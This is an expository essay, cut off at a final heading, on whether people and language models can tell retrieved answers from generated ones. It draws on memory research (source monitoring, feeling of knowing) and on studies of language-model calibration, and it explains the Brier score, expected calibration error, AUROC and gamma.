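# Knowing whether one is retrieving or generating: calibrated self-knowledge in people and language models

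## What it means to retrieve, to generate and to be calibrated

Metacognition is monitoring one's own mental processes and acting on what one notices. Part of it is monitoring how one answers questions. A person can answer by recalling something learned earlier or by putting together something that sounds right, and the two can feel alike. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce answers in both ways, and the results read alike. Psychologists and computer scientists both ask whether a reasoner can tell which it has done, and how much its confidence helps someone decide whether to believe the answer.

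Two people are asked which country Astrid Lindgren, the author of *Pippi Longstocking*, was born in. One has read a biography of her and answers "Sweden" from memory. The other has never heard of her but answers "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name to draw this distinction in language models. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may continue with "Sweden" because it learned that fact in training, or because people with Swedish-sounding names are mostly born in Sweden. Both methods give the right answer here, and they give different answers only when the name is misleading, as it might be for a woman born in Chicago to Korean parents.

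Retrieval means producing an answer from a stored trace of something learned or experienced. Generation means constructing a plausible answer without a stored trace of that particular answer. Reconstruction lies between them and draws partly on stored detail and partly on general knowledge. For example, a reader who is asked which country Lindgren came from might remember only that Lindgren grew up in Småland, and reconstruct the answer from knowing that Småland is in Sweden.

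### Events, facts and lost sources

Retrieval is hard to tell from generation partly because most stored facts don't come with a memory of learning them. Psychologists since Endel Tulving have distinguished memory for events (episodic memory) from memory for facts (semantic memory). Gentry and Buckner (2024), in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, describe an episodic memory as representing something from one's own past, in its time and place, and often bringing a sense of reliving it. A memory that Columbus sailed in 1492 is semantic. It also includes what happened, where and when, but nobody alive relives it. Semantic memories can also be about one's own life. An adult may know about an early childhood accident from family stories without remembering it.

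In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with severe amnesia to whom he had read a story. A few minutes later she could supply details of it, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and thought the details had crossed her mind by chance. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied this effect experimentally in *Retrieval without Recollection*. Two experimenters told eight memory-impaired patients made-up facts that the patients could have learned only from them, such as that the father of the comedian Bob Hope was a fireman, and repeated each question after one or four others. In nearly 40% of the cases where patients answered correctly, they failed to recollect that either experimenter had told them the fact. In 30% of these cases they made up a source, such as a newspaper article. In the other 70% they said they had guessed or worked out the answer,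 which means they believed they had generated an answer that they had actually retrieved.

Healthy students seldom lost the source so completely. They recalled 55% of the made-up facts after twenty minutes and 31% after a week. When they recalled a fact, they nearly always knew that it came from one of the two experimenters, but they often forgot which. Across all the facts, they named the right experimenter 69% of the time after twenty minutes and 55% after a week, when guessing between the two would give 50%. After a week, then, they still remembered a fair part of the facts but almost nothing about who had told them. This does not prove that memory for the source always fades faster, because memory for the facts faded too. A 1977 experiment that Schacter and colleagues cite allows a cleaner comparison, because chance was 50% on both of its tests. Two days after seeing photographs of faces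 in two different rooms, students picked out the faces they had seen 96% of the time and the right room 58% of the time.

The size of the gap depends on how people learn. In *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging*, Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1991) gave older adults extra exposures until they recalled as many facts as young adults. They were still worse at naming which speaker had read a fact when each speaker had read facts in long blocks, but not when the speakers had alternated at random.

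People can remember a fact after forgetting its source, partly because they encounter the same fact in different settings, such as school, a newspaper and conversation. *Competitive Trace Theory* proposes a mechanism that fits this, in which each act of recall stores a slightly altered version of the memory. In this theory, details common to many versions settle in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, while details specific to one occasion remain fleeting. Poor attention during learning also contributes, because it harms memory for the source more than recognition of the item itself, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*.

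Memories of single events also shift over time towards what the events meant, a process psychologists call semanticization. Lifanov, Linde-Domingo and Wimber (2021), in *Feature-specific reaction times reveal a semanticisation of memories over time*, had people learn pairings of verbs with pictures and then recall the pictures repeatedly, both immediately and two days later. They recalled a picture's meaning faster than its appearance, and the gap widened over the two days. *Time-dependent memory transformation in hippocampus and neocortex is semantic in nature* found a similar shift using brain imaging. Activity that reflected an event's meaning grew over time in prefrontal and parietal cortex, while activity specific to the event declined in the front of the hippocampus, a brain structure that memory for events depends on.

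Researchers still dispute whether memory for events and memory for facts are two separate systems. The case for separation relies on patients such as Jon, the subject of *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, whose condition leaves him with very poor memory for events. He learned new facts more slowly than other people did, but twelve weeks later he recalled 17% of the facts from one session and 33% from another, compared with 20% and 41% for healthy controls. Gentry and Buckner object that nobody can show that an injury disabled only memory for events, and that patients with supposedly pure losses often turn out to have subtle trouble with facts as well. Jon's slow learning fits that objection. Gentry and Buckner prefer a continuum, along which memories of events gradually turn into knowledge of facts and people assemble remembered events partly out of facts. On either account, a person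 can retrieve a fact without remembering having learned it, and must then judge by other means where it came from, which psychologists call source monitoring.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After training, the network keeps its weights but has no separate copy of the text.

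To answer a question, the program first cuts the question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The MLP behaves somewhat like a reference table. It compares the incoming numbers with many learned patterns, called keys, and adds in the content paired with the matching keys, called values. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews experiments, some of which edited individual facts inside models, and finds strong evidence that MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge. But a fact such as Lindgren's birthplace isn't stored in a single cell of the table. Many keys match a little, several layers contribute, and the same weights are used for many facts.

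After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. Each probability applies to a token rather than a claim. After "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the continuations "Sweden", "Vimmerby" and "1907" are all correct and share the probability, so a low probability for any one of them does not necessarily indicate doubt about the facts.

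Engineers call this whole loop "generation", whatever the answer is based on. In the narrower sense used here, a model retrieves when its weights hold the particular fact and the computation uses it. Saynova and colleagues built test sets for three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, to separate retrieval from other ways of reaching an answer. They counted an answer as guesswork if it changed when they reworded the question. To find answers based on what they call heuristics, they asked about invented people, about whom no model could have memorised anything, and kept the answers that stayed the same across at least five wordings. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it was correct and stable, it concerned a well-known subject, and their filters found no clue to it in the name or the phrasing.

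Saynova and colleagues then used causal tracing, a method that scrambles the subject's name inside the network and restores the original numbers one place at a time to see where doing so recovers the answer. For exact recall, the decisive place was the MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. For guesswork, it was the late layers at the end of the prompt. Heuristic answers had no single decisive place. They also found that earlier work had overcounted recall by treating every correct answer as recall. Of 1,209 correct answers in one widely used dataset, 510 probably rested on heuristics, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

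The two processes therefore leave different marks inside these small models, even when the output is the same word. Part of the difference may reflect how familiar the name was, since the heuristic cases all involved invented people and the recall cases well-known ones. Researchers can measure the difference from outside, but that doesn't show that the model can use it.

A model also keeps no record of which training text supplied an answer, so someone has to search for it from outside. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches a model's full training data, trillions of tokens, for word-for-word matches to its output within seconds. A match shows where the model may have learned a phrase, but it does not establish that this document, rather than one of many similar ones, influenced the output. Methods that examine the model itself ought to be better at establishing this, but so far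 they have trouble finding even a text that states the fact in the answer. In one test in *DATE-LM* (2025), using a model with a billion weights, an ordinary keyword search found 78% of the supporting texts within its top fifty results, while the best method based on the model's internals found 23%. The test favours keyword search because it counts a text as correct for supporting the fact, whether or not that text shaped the answer.

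In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models further on invented encyclopedia articles, so the researchers knew where each fact came from. The best existing search method placed the right article among its top ten candidates 37.3% of the time on average, and a scoring system they trained for the purpose reached 52.2%. Many of the questions were disguised or noisy, which made the search harder. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) redesigns the network so that links to training data are part of the prediction itself, which they are not in ordinary models.

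A model can usually tell where text came from if the text is still in its context window, which holds what the model is currently processing. In the first experiment of *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to judge whether they had produced a word or been given it. They almost always recognised their own words because those words were still in the window. Similarly, a model that runs a web search before answering can cite the pages it found because they are in the window. A fact recalled from the weights comes with no such record of its source, much like a fact an adult learned at school.

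### Truth, origin and confidence

People often confuse three separate questions: whether an answer is true, where it came from and how sure the reasoner is of it. An adult who learned at school that Pluto is the ninth planet retrieves an answer that astronomers no longer accept. The neighbour who guessed from the sound of Lindgren's name generated a true answer. Claparède's patient retrieved but thought that she had not. The case that matters most for language models is a consistent answer that does not come from a stored fact. In tests by Saynova and colleagues, GPT-2 XL produced thousands of answers about invented people, and the answers stayed the same however the question was worded.

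The usual vocabulary also mixes these questions. A confabulation is a false account that someone makes up without realizing it and without intending to deceive, so the word covers both truth and origin. Hallucination usually means a false statement that a language model presents as fact, wherever it came from. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the word for confident errors, which brings in the third question.

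Language models have two kinds of confidence. Intrinsic confidence is how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Verbalized confidence is what the model states in its output, such as "90%" or "I think". The two can differ, and either can be high when the answer is wrong or low when it is right.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. Discrimination, which psychologists call resolution or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sahar, Sidi and Makovski (2020), in *A Metacognitive Perspective of Visual Working Memory With Rich Complex Objects*, treat the two as independent measures. For example, someone who gives every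 answer with 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose several reasoners answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Reasoner A gives 60% confidence every time. Reasoner B gives 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Reasoner C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but gives 99% on the first and 80% on the second.

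| Reasoner | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 | undefined |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group is averaged across groups, with larger groups given more weight. A and B have no gap in any group. C is off by 9 points on one half and 50 on the other, which averages to 29.5, or 0.30 after rounding. Psychologists have often used a coarser measure, the bias index, which is average confidence minus average accuracy; a positive value means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald (2026), in *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task*, use the absolute value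 of this difference. Over a whole task, both versions can miss large errors that cancel out. If B gave 30% to the good half and 90% to the bad half, average confidence would still equal average accuracy, at 60%, but the expected calibration error would rise to 0.60.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers, there are 2,400 pairs. For A, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. For B, the right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and lower confidence in 15 × 5 = 75, and the other 750 are ties, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81. Yona and colleagues report that published values for language models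 on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

Psychologists usually use the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which is based on the same pairs but leaves out ties. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the sum of the two. B's gamma is (1,575 − 75) / (1,575 + 75) = 0.91, and A has none because all its pairs are ties. In an experiment by Sahar and colleagues, 22 students saw six pictures in different places, pointed to where one of them had been and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their average gamma was 0.52. Gamma runs from −1 to 1, with zero for guessing, and it overstates the ability of anyone who uses few levels of confidence, so a person's gamma and a model's AUROC are not directly comparable. Neither measure corrects for the difficulty of the task, which is why some researchers prefer meta-d′.

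The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. For A, the 60 right answers contribute 0.4² each and the 40 wrong ones 0.6² each, for a total of 24, or 0.24 per answer. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a reasoner does best on average by stating the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the reasoner states confidence c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The reasoner can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score.

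C has a worse Brier score than A, even though C's confidence helps distinguish good answers from bad and A's does not. A listener might still prefer C, because anyone who has watched C for a while can learn to read "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 30%, and then has the same information B would give. The listener can't do this with A, whose confidence is the same for every answer. Yona and colleagues use the same case as A, a constant confidence of 0.6 with 60% of answers right, to show that perfect calibration is possible with no discrimination at all. A and B are both calibrated, but only B's confidence helps a listener decide which answers to check. The listener can accept the first 50 answers, five of which are wrong, and check the other 50, which contain 35 of the 40 mistakes.

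These scores don't depend on where an answer came from. B might have retrieved all of the confident answers, or many of them might be good guesses based on the sound of a name. There are three competing views of how a reasoner could come to have confidence like B's. On the first, a reasoner has some direct access to whether a memory trace is stored, so it can sense what it knows even when it can't recall the answer. On the second, it has no such access and infers what it knows from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how familiar the question seems. On the third, remembering is itself a kind of generating, so retrieved and constructed answers differ in degree and there may be no sharp line for a reasoner to detect.

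## The view that a reasoner can sense what it knows

People are often sure that they know a name even though they can't produce it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. If people have some direct access to what is stored in their memory, the feeling could come from the stored name itself, and it should then be a good guide to what they know. Experiments since the 1960s have found that the feeling is more accurate than chance. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that language models can also predict which questions they will answer correctly.

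### Predicting recognition after recall fails

Hart (1965) introduced a three-step test in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Students first tried to answer general-knowledge questions such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" For each question they missed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test on the missed questions, choosing, for example, from Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In both of Hart's experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the predictions were fairly accurate. The participants had not recalled any of these answers, so they must have had some other information about which ones they knew.

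Later experiments measured how accurate such predictions are. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) had 32 students answer questions until each had missed 21, then rank the missed questions by how likely they were to recognise the answer. The students recognised 49% of the answers from four choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The average gamma between their rankings and their recognition was 0.29, which means that when a student recognised one answer and missed another, the student had ranked the recognised one higher about 65% of the time. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) found a weaker effect in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, which used questions that students could rarely answer. The students recognised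 33.7% of the answers they had failed to recall, and their feelings of knowing separated these from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.55.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate the accuracy of the feeling, because people can pick the right answer by luck or by ruling out the others. Nelson and colleagues therefore added a test with no choices. They flashed the missing answer on a screen, at first for about 27 milliseconds, and made each flash slightly longer than the last until the student could read the word. Students needed fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew, although the relationship was weak (gamma of −0.16).

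### Words on the tip of the tongue

A stronger form of the same experience is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a word seems about to come. *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge* (Koriat, 1994) describes a 1966 study by Roger Brown and David McNeill in which people in this state guessed the missing word's first letter, number of syllables and stressed syllable fairly accurately. People can also know part of a missing word's meaning. In an unpublished study from Koriat's laboratory, participants who could not recall the translation of a supposedly Somali word could still judge whether its meaning was good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive, even a week later. Schacter and Worling (1985), in *Attribute Information and the Feeling-of-Knowing*, found that participants identified attributes of a missing word more accurately when they felt they knew the word than when they felt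 they did not.

People can also describe how a successful memory comes to them. Tulving distinguished remembering from knowing. Someone who recognises a word from an earlier list may remember reading it, or may know that it was on the list without remembering reading it. Kihlstrom (2019), in *Varieties of Recollective Experience*, ran four experiments on this distinction and argued for a third state, a bare feeling that the word is familiar. Knowing and feeling differed in how quickly people responded, and the way people had processed the words during study affected the two differently. This suggests that people were reporting real differences in how they had recognised a word.

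*Evidence for a metacognitive awareness of autobiographical memory organisation* (Carreras and Moulin, 2023) cites an experiment that bears more directly on the difference between retrieving and constructing. People described aloud how memories from their own lives came to mind, and independent judges could tell from the descriptions whether a memory had come directly or the person had worked towards it from cues. However, both are ways of reaching a memory, so the experiment doesn't show that people can tell a memory from an invention.

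### The trace-access hypothesis

According to the trace-access hypothesis, the mind has a monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, separately from the process that retrieves the item's content. Koriat compares this monitor to a computer's file directory, which the computer can check to see whether a file exists without opening it.

Hart later proposed a version with two thresholds. Suppose that the link between a question and its stored answer has strength s, that recall requires a strength of R, and that the feeling of knowing requires a lower strength, F:

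- s > R: the person recalls the answer.
- F < s < R: the person can't recall the answer but feels they know it.
- s < F: the person can't recall the answer and feels they don't know it.

Nelson and colleagues point out that the proposal is hard to test because nobody can measure s directly. But experimenters can vary how well people learn something. In a 1982 experiment that Nelson and colleagues describe, people studied some items until they had recalled them correctly once and others until they had recalled them correctly four times. More learning led to a stronger feeling of knowing for the items they later failed to recall. The feeling did not predict recognition for items learned to one correct answer, but its correlation with recognition was 0.40 for items learned to four.

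Hart also argued that such a monitor would be useful. Human memory often fails to produce what it contains, so a person who could tell whether an answer was stored would not waste time searching for a missing one or relearning one they already had. Evidence on how long people search partly fits this argument. When students in the 1984 experiments gave no answer to a question, they had searched longer if they had a stronger feeling of knowing. For questions they answered wrongly, this relationship disappeared or reversed.

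If monitoring and retrieval are separate, a person could correctly sense that they know a name while the wrong name keeps coming to mind. Koriat describes spending a day trying to recall the author of a book on thinking, sure that he knew the name and that it contained a W and an N. He eventually recalled the name, McKellar, which has neither letter. The letters probably came from Wason, the editor of another book on thinking. On the trace-access hypothesis, the monitor had detected "McKellar" all along. Koriat prefers the explanation that the letters made him feel he knew the name, even though they belonged to the wrong one.

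### Language models that judge their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study for language models. Its models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion weights, are now of historical interest. Most of the experiments used models trained only to predict text.

The researchers first gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability on each lettered option with how often that option was right. The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration almost always improved with size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model could therefore be well calibrated among given options without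 being able to judge whether any of them was true.

To test this more directly, Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(True). After the model answers a question, they show it the question with this proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, the missing last words of passages, mathematical word problems and short computer programs. P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated without solved examples, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. Judgements of short answers improved further when the prompt also included several other answers the model had given to the same question.

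P(True) is a judgement about a claim, and the model has no explicit way of knowing that the claim was its own. A second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is a prediction about the model itself, made before it answers. For each trivia question, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model and counted the number k that were right. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network so that this output, p, would predict the model's success rate from the question alone. For one question, training reduces the quantity

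−k log p − (30 − k) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = k/30. A model that answers a question correctly in 20 of 30 attempts thus learns to give it a P(IK) of about 67%.

Kadavath and colleagues then tested whether a 52-billion-parameter model trained in this way on trivia could predict its success on other tasks. They compared it with a model trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and programming. Neither model's P(IK) training included the mathematical word problems.

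| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

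P(IK) trained on trivia transferred worst to predicting missing words. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would get, because the model gave low values to nearly every passage, including those it could complete. In arithmetic, P(IK) separated the problems the model could solve from the others very well, but training on arithmetic still cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. Training on trivia helped the model rank questions in other areas, but it often had to learn separately how high its confidence should be.

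P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained the answer. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. This makes sense for a prediction of success, but it means a high P(IK) doesn't show that the fact is stored in the weights, because the model might instead read the answer in the prompt or calculate it.

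Later researchers have found internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which supports the idea of a readable signal. However, the AUROC values that Yona and colleagues report show that confidence still does not separate many right answers from wrong ones.

### Confident errors as failures of reporting

If knowing produces a signal that a reasoner can read, then someone who confidently gives a made-up answer usually had a warning and didn't report it. Better incentives or training should then remove most confident errors. Not wanting to look stupid gives people a reason to overstate what they know. Nelson and colleagues suggest that ranking questions against each other reduces this problem, since someone who claims to know every answer still can't rank every question first.

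Language models can also have more information about their accuracy than their stated probabilities suggest. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. These models seemed badly calibrated because their probabilities were too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly across the options, largely restored calibration on three tests. The training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information behind it. The researchers warned that heavier training of this kind might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

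Even a perfect monitor would leave some confident errors, because it would detect whether an answer is stored, not whether it is true. Better reporting can remove most confident errors only if most of them come from missing knowledge rather than stored falsehoods, such as the belief that Pluto is the ninth planet.

### Whether a correct prediction requires access to a trace

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, objects that people predict many events without a monitor for them, so they may predict their own recognition from clues too. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may remember a geography class that covered every major capital, and reasonably expect to recognise the name. Norman and colleagues' results support this. Feelings of knowing predicted recognition when students could report something correct about the missing answer (an AUROC of 0.59), but not when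 they couldn't (0.51). A monitor that worked independently of retrieval should have helped in both cases. A defender of trace access could reply that when people can report nothing about an answer, its trace is probably among the weakest and so the hardest to detect.

Defenders can also point out that the feeling contains information specific to the person. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, found that students' own feelings of knowing predicted their performance better than other people's average feelings did. If students were only judging how well known an answer is in general, the average should have done at least as well. But the question's difficulty for other people predicted performance best, so students would have done better to rely on that public information than on their own feelings. The private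 information also need not come from a trace of the answer, since a student could be drawing on the memory of having taken a geography class.

People's accuracy also depends on the instructions they receive. Hart's definition combined the feeling that one knows something with the feeling that one could identify it on a later test. *Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments from the Subject's Perspective* reports that people were considerably more accurate when they concentrated on predicting the test than when they assessed what they knew. This is a difficulty for trace access, because a monitor should be most accurate when people assess what they know. However, the paper concludes that its results also weaken one of the rival explanations, that the feeling comes from how familiar the question seems.

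Kadavath and colleagues faced the same objection, since P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-weight models, A and B, which had the same design but different training texts, on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 40.9% on A's questions and 47.7% on its own. General difficulty can't explain both results, because each set of questions would have to be both easier and harder than the other. But the differences are only about six percentage points, and they don't establish that either model detected a stored answer, since each could have learned which subjects it tends to get right.

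## The view that a reasoner infers what it knows from cues

On the inferential view, people judge what they know from indirect evidence, much as a model could predict whether it will answer a question correctly from the question's subject. This evidence is usually good, which would explain why people's judgements of their own knowledge are better than chance.

### How people work out where a memory came from

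In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they imagined by examining the memories themselves. They called this reality monitoring. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out a broader framework that covers every kind of source, and applied it to eyewitness testimony, unintentional plagiarism and fiction that people come to mistake for fact.

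The framework's central claim is that a memory usually has no label showing where it came from, so people have to infer its origin. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, describe the evidence people use. Memories of real events tend to include more perceptual detail, such as colours and sounds, and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of mental effort, such as the work of forming an image. People also consider whether a memory is plausible, given what else they know. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) suggest that someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

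People usually make these judgements quickly and without noticing. When a mistake would be serious, they may think more slowly, look for further memories and check whether they fit together. Both methods can fail because the differences between sources hold only on average, and some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events.

The same reasoning applies to facts. When a fact comes to mind without any detail about when or where it was learned, a person may attribute it to general knowledge or inference. This could explain why many of the amnesic patients tested by Schacter and colleagues believed they had guessed a fact they had learned a moment earlier. They did not remember hearing it, so guessing was a reasonable explanation.

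### Did I lock the door?

Suppose a woman driving to work wonders whether she locked her front door or only thought about it. She remembers turning the key, the click of the lock and the cold handle. She quickly concludes that she locked it, because actions usually leave details like these in memory, while intentions usually leave only a thought such as "I must lock the door".

If she is still worried, she may look for more evidence. She might recall that a neighbour greeted her while she was turning the key, or notice that the key is in the pocket where she always puts it after locking up. She might also reason that she locks the door every morning and probably did so today.

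Each step can go wrong:

- The click and the cold handle may come from yesterday. She has locked the same door hundreds of times, and the memories are nearly identical.
- She may have pictured turning the key so vividly that the image now resembles a memory of doing it.
- She may have locked the door while thinking about a meeting. She then has few details to remember and wrongly concludes that she forgot.
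- Her reasoning from habit gives the right answer on almost every day except the one on which she forgot.

In the last case she has constructed a plausible account of the morning, and it could feel much like remembering.

### Imagined voices and completed pairs

If memories had labels marking them as real or imagined, making an imagined event resemble a real one shouldn't affect how well people tell them apart. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) tested this in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*. In their experiment, 24 students listened to an assistant say some words and imagined saying or hearing others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the voice of a different assistant, and a third in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. A few minutes later, they took a surprise test in which they had to say whether each word was heard,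 imagined or new.

| Voice in which students imagined words | Old and new words correctly told apart | Origin correctly identified, among words recognised as old |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 84% | 89% |
| A different assistant's | 77% | 78% |
| The speaker's | 80% | 62% |

Guessing between heard and imagined would give 50% in the last column. The groups did not differ significantly in recognising the words, so poorer memory for the words can't explain why the third group was so bad at telling which words it had heard and which it had imagined. Students who had imagined the speaker's voice thought they had heard more than half of the imagined words they recognised, compared with about 13% for students who had used their own voice.

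The groups had only seven to nine members each, but a second experiment found the same effect. Fifteen women imagined some words in their own voice and others in the voice of a woman on tape. They could tell imagined words from heard ones 75% of the time when they had imagined their own voice and 64% of the time when they had imagined hers. These results don't rule out a faint label that people combine with other evidence, but they show that people rely heavily on how a memory seems.

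Garrison and colleagues tested 45 people with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the participants saw or heard both words, and sometimes they got only "Laurel and" and had to supply the rest. They then said or thought the whole pair. In a later test, they were worse at identifying words they had supplied as their own if the task had used sound rather than print, probably because an imagined word resembles a spoken word more than a printed one. Weak memories can't explain the confusion in general, because people recognised the words they had supplied better than the words they had been given.

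Participants also mistook their own words for presented ones more often than the reverse. One explanation, which psychologists call the "it had to be you" effect, is that people expect to remember producing a word. If they remember no effort, they conclude that it came from outside. By the same logic, people should be especially likely to mistake an answer they constructed easily for one they learned. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because participants who completed "Laurel and" with "Hardy" were retrieving a well-known name. It measured whether they knew who had supplied the word on that occasion, not whether they could tell retrieving from constructing.

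### Ease and familiarity as signs of knowledge

Koriat's cue-utilization account extends this approach from the origin of memories to people's confidence in them. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, describe two ways people can form such judgements. They can reason from beliefs about memory, so a man who knows he is bad with names may doubt a name even if it came to him at once. They can also rely on the experience of remembering. An answer that comes quickly and easily feels like a strong memory, and the person trusts it more without deciding to. Psychologists call this ease retrieval fluency.

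Fluency is a sensible guide because well-learned answers usually come faster. But researchers can make a wrong answer come faster too. In an earlier experiment that Gustafsson and colleagues describe, people saw possible answers to general-knowledge questions, some right and some wrong, before taking a test on them. On the test, people were faster and more confident when they gave answers they had seen, whether or not those answers were right.

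This shows that confidence can rise when accuracy does not, but it doesn't refute the trace-access hypothesis. Seeing a wrong answer stores a trace of it, which a monitor that detects traces would correctly detect. A better test would make the question more familiar without giving people any answer to store.

In 1992 the psychologists Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter tested this view with arithmetic problems. People saw some problems many times and gradually learned the answers. For each problem, they had to decide very quickly whether to retrieve the answer or work it out. The researchers then showed familiar pairs of numbers with a different operation, so these were new problems whose answers nobody had learned. People still often chose to retrieve, and they did so more often the more they had seen the numbers. They felt they knew the answer because they recognised parts of the question.

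This result is particularly relevant because people were judging whether they could retrieve an answer or would have to generate it, but they had to decide almost immediately, before they could search their memory. Familiarity may matter most for this first impression and less once people have tried to recall the answer. This might help reconcile the result with *Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments from the Subject's Perspective*, which found evidence against familiarity as the source of the feeling of knowing. For slower judgements, Koriat emphasises what comes to mind during the search, including wrong fragments, such as the letters that made him feel he knew McKellar's name.

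Gustafsson and colleagues looked for signs of fluency in how witnesses speak. They showed 22 students a one-minute film in which a man stabs another at a bus stop, then interviewed them about it. Later the students rated their confidence in each detail they had reported. The researchers counted pauses of more than two seconds, fillers such as "well" and "uhm", and hedges such as "I think". When the students were right, they paused and hedged less and were more confident.

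If confidence comes entirely from effort during retrieval, it should not help predict accuracy once researchers account for that effort. An earlier study using the same film found this, but in the 2019 study, effort explained only part of the link between confidence and accuracy. A defender of trace access could attribute the rest to direct knowledge of the memory, but it could equally come from evidence the researchers didn't measure, such as how vivid the memory was. Hedges such as "I think" also complicate the analysis, because they express confidence as well as being a sign of effort.

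### Confidence as agreement among considerations

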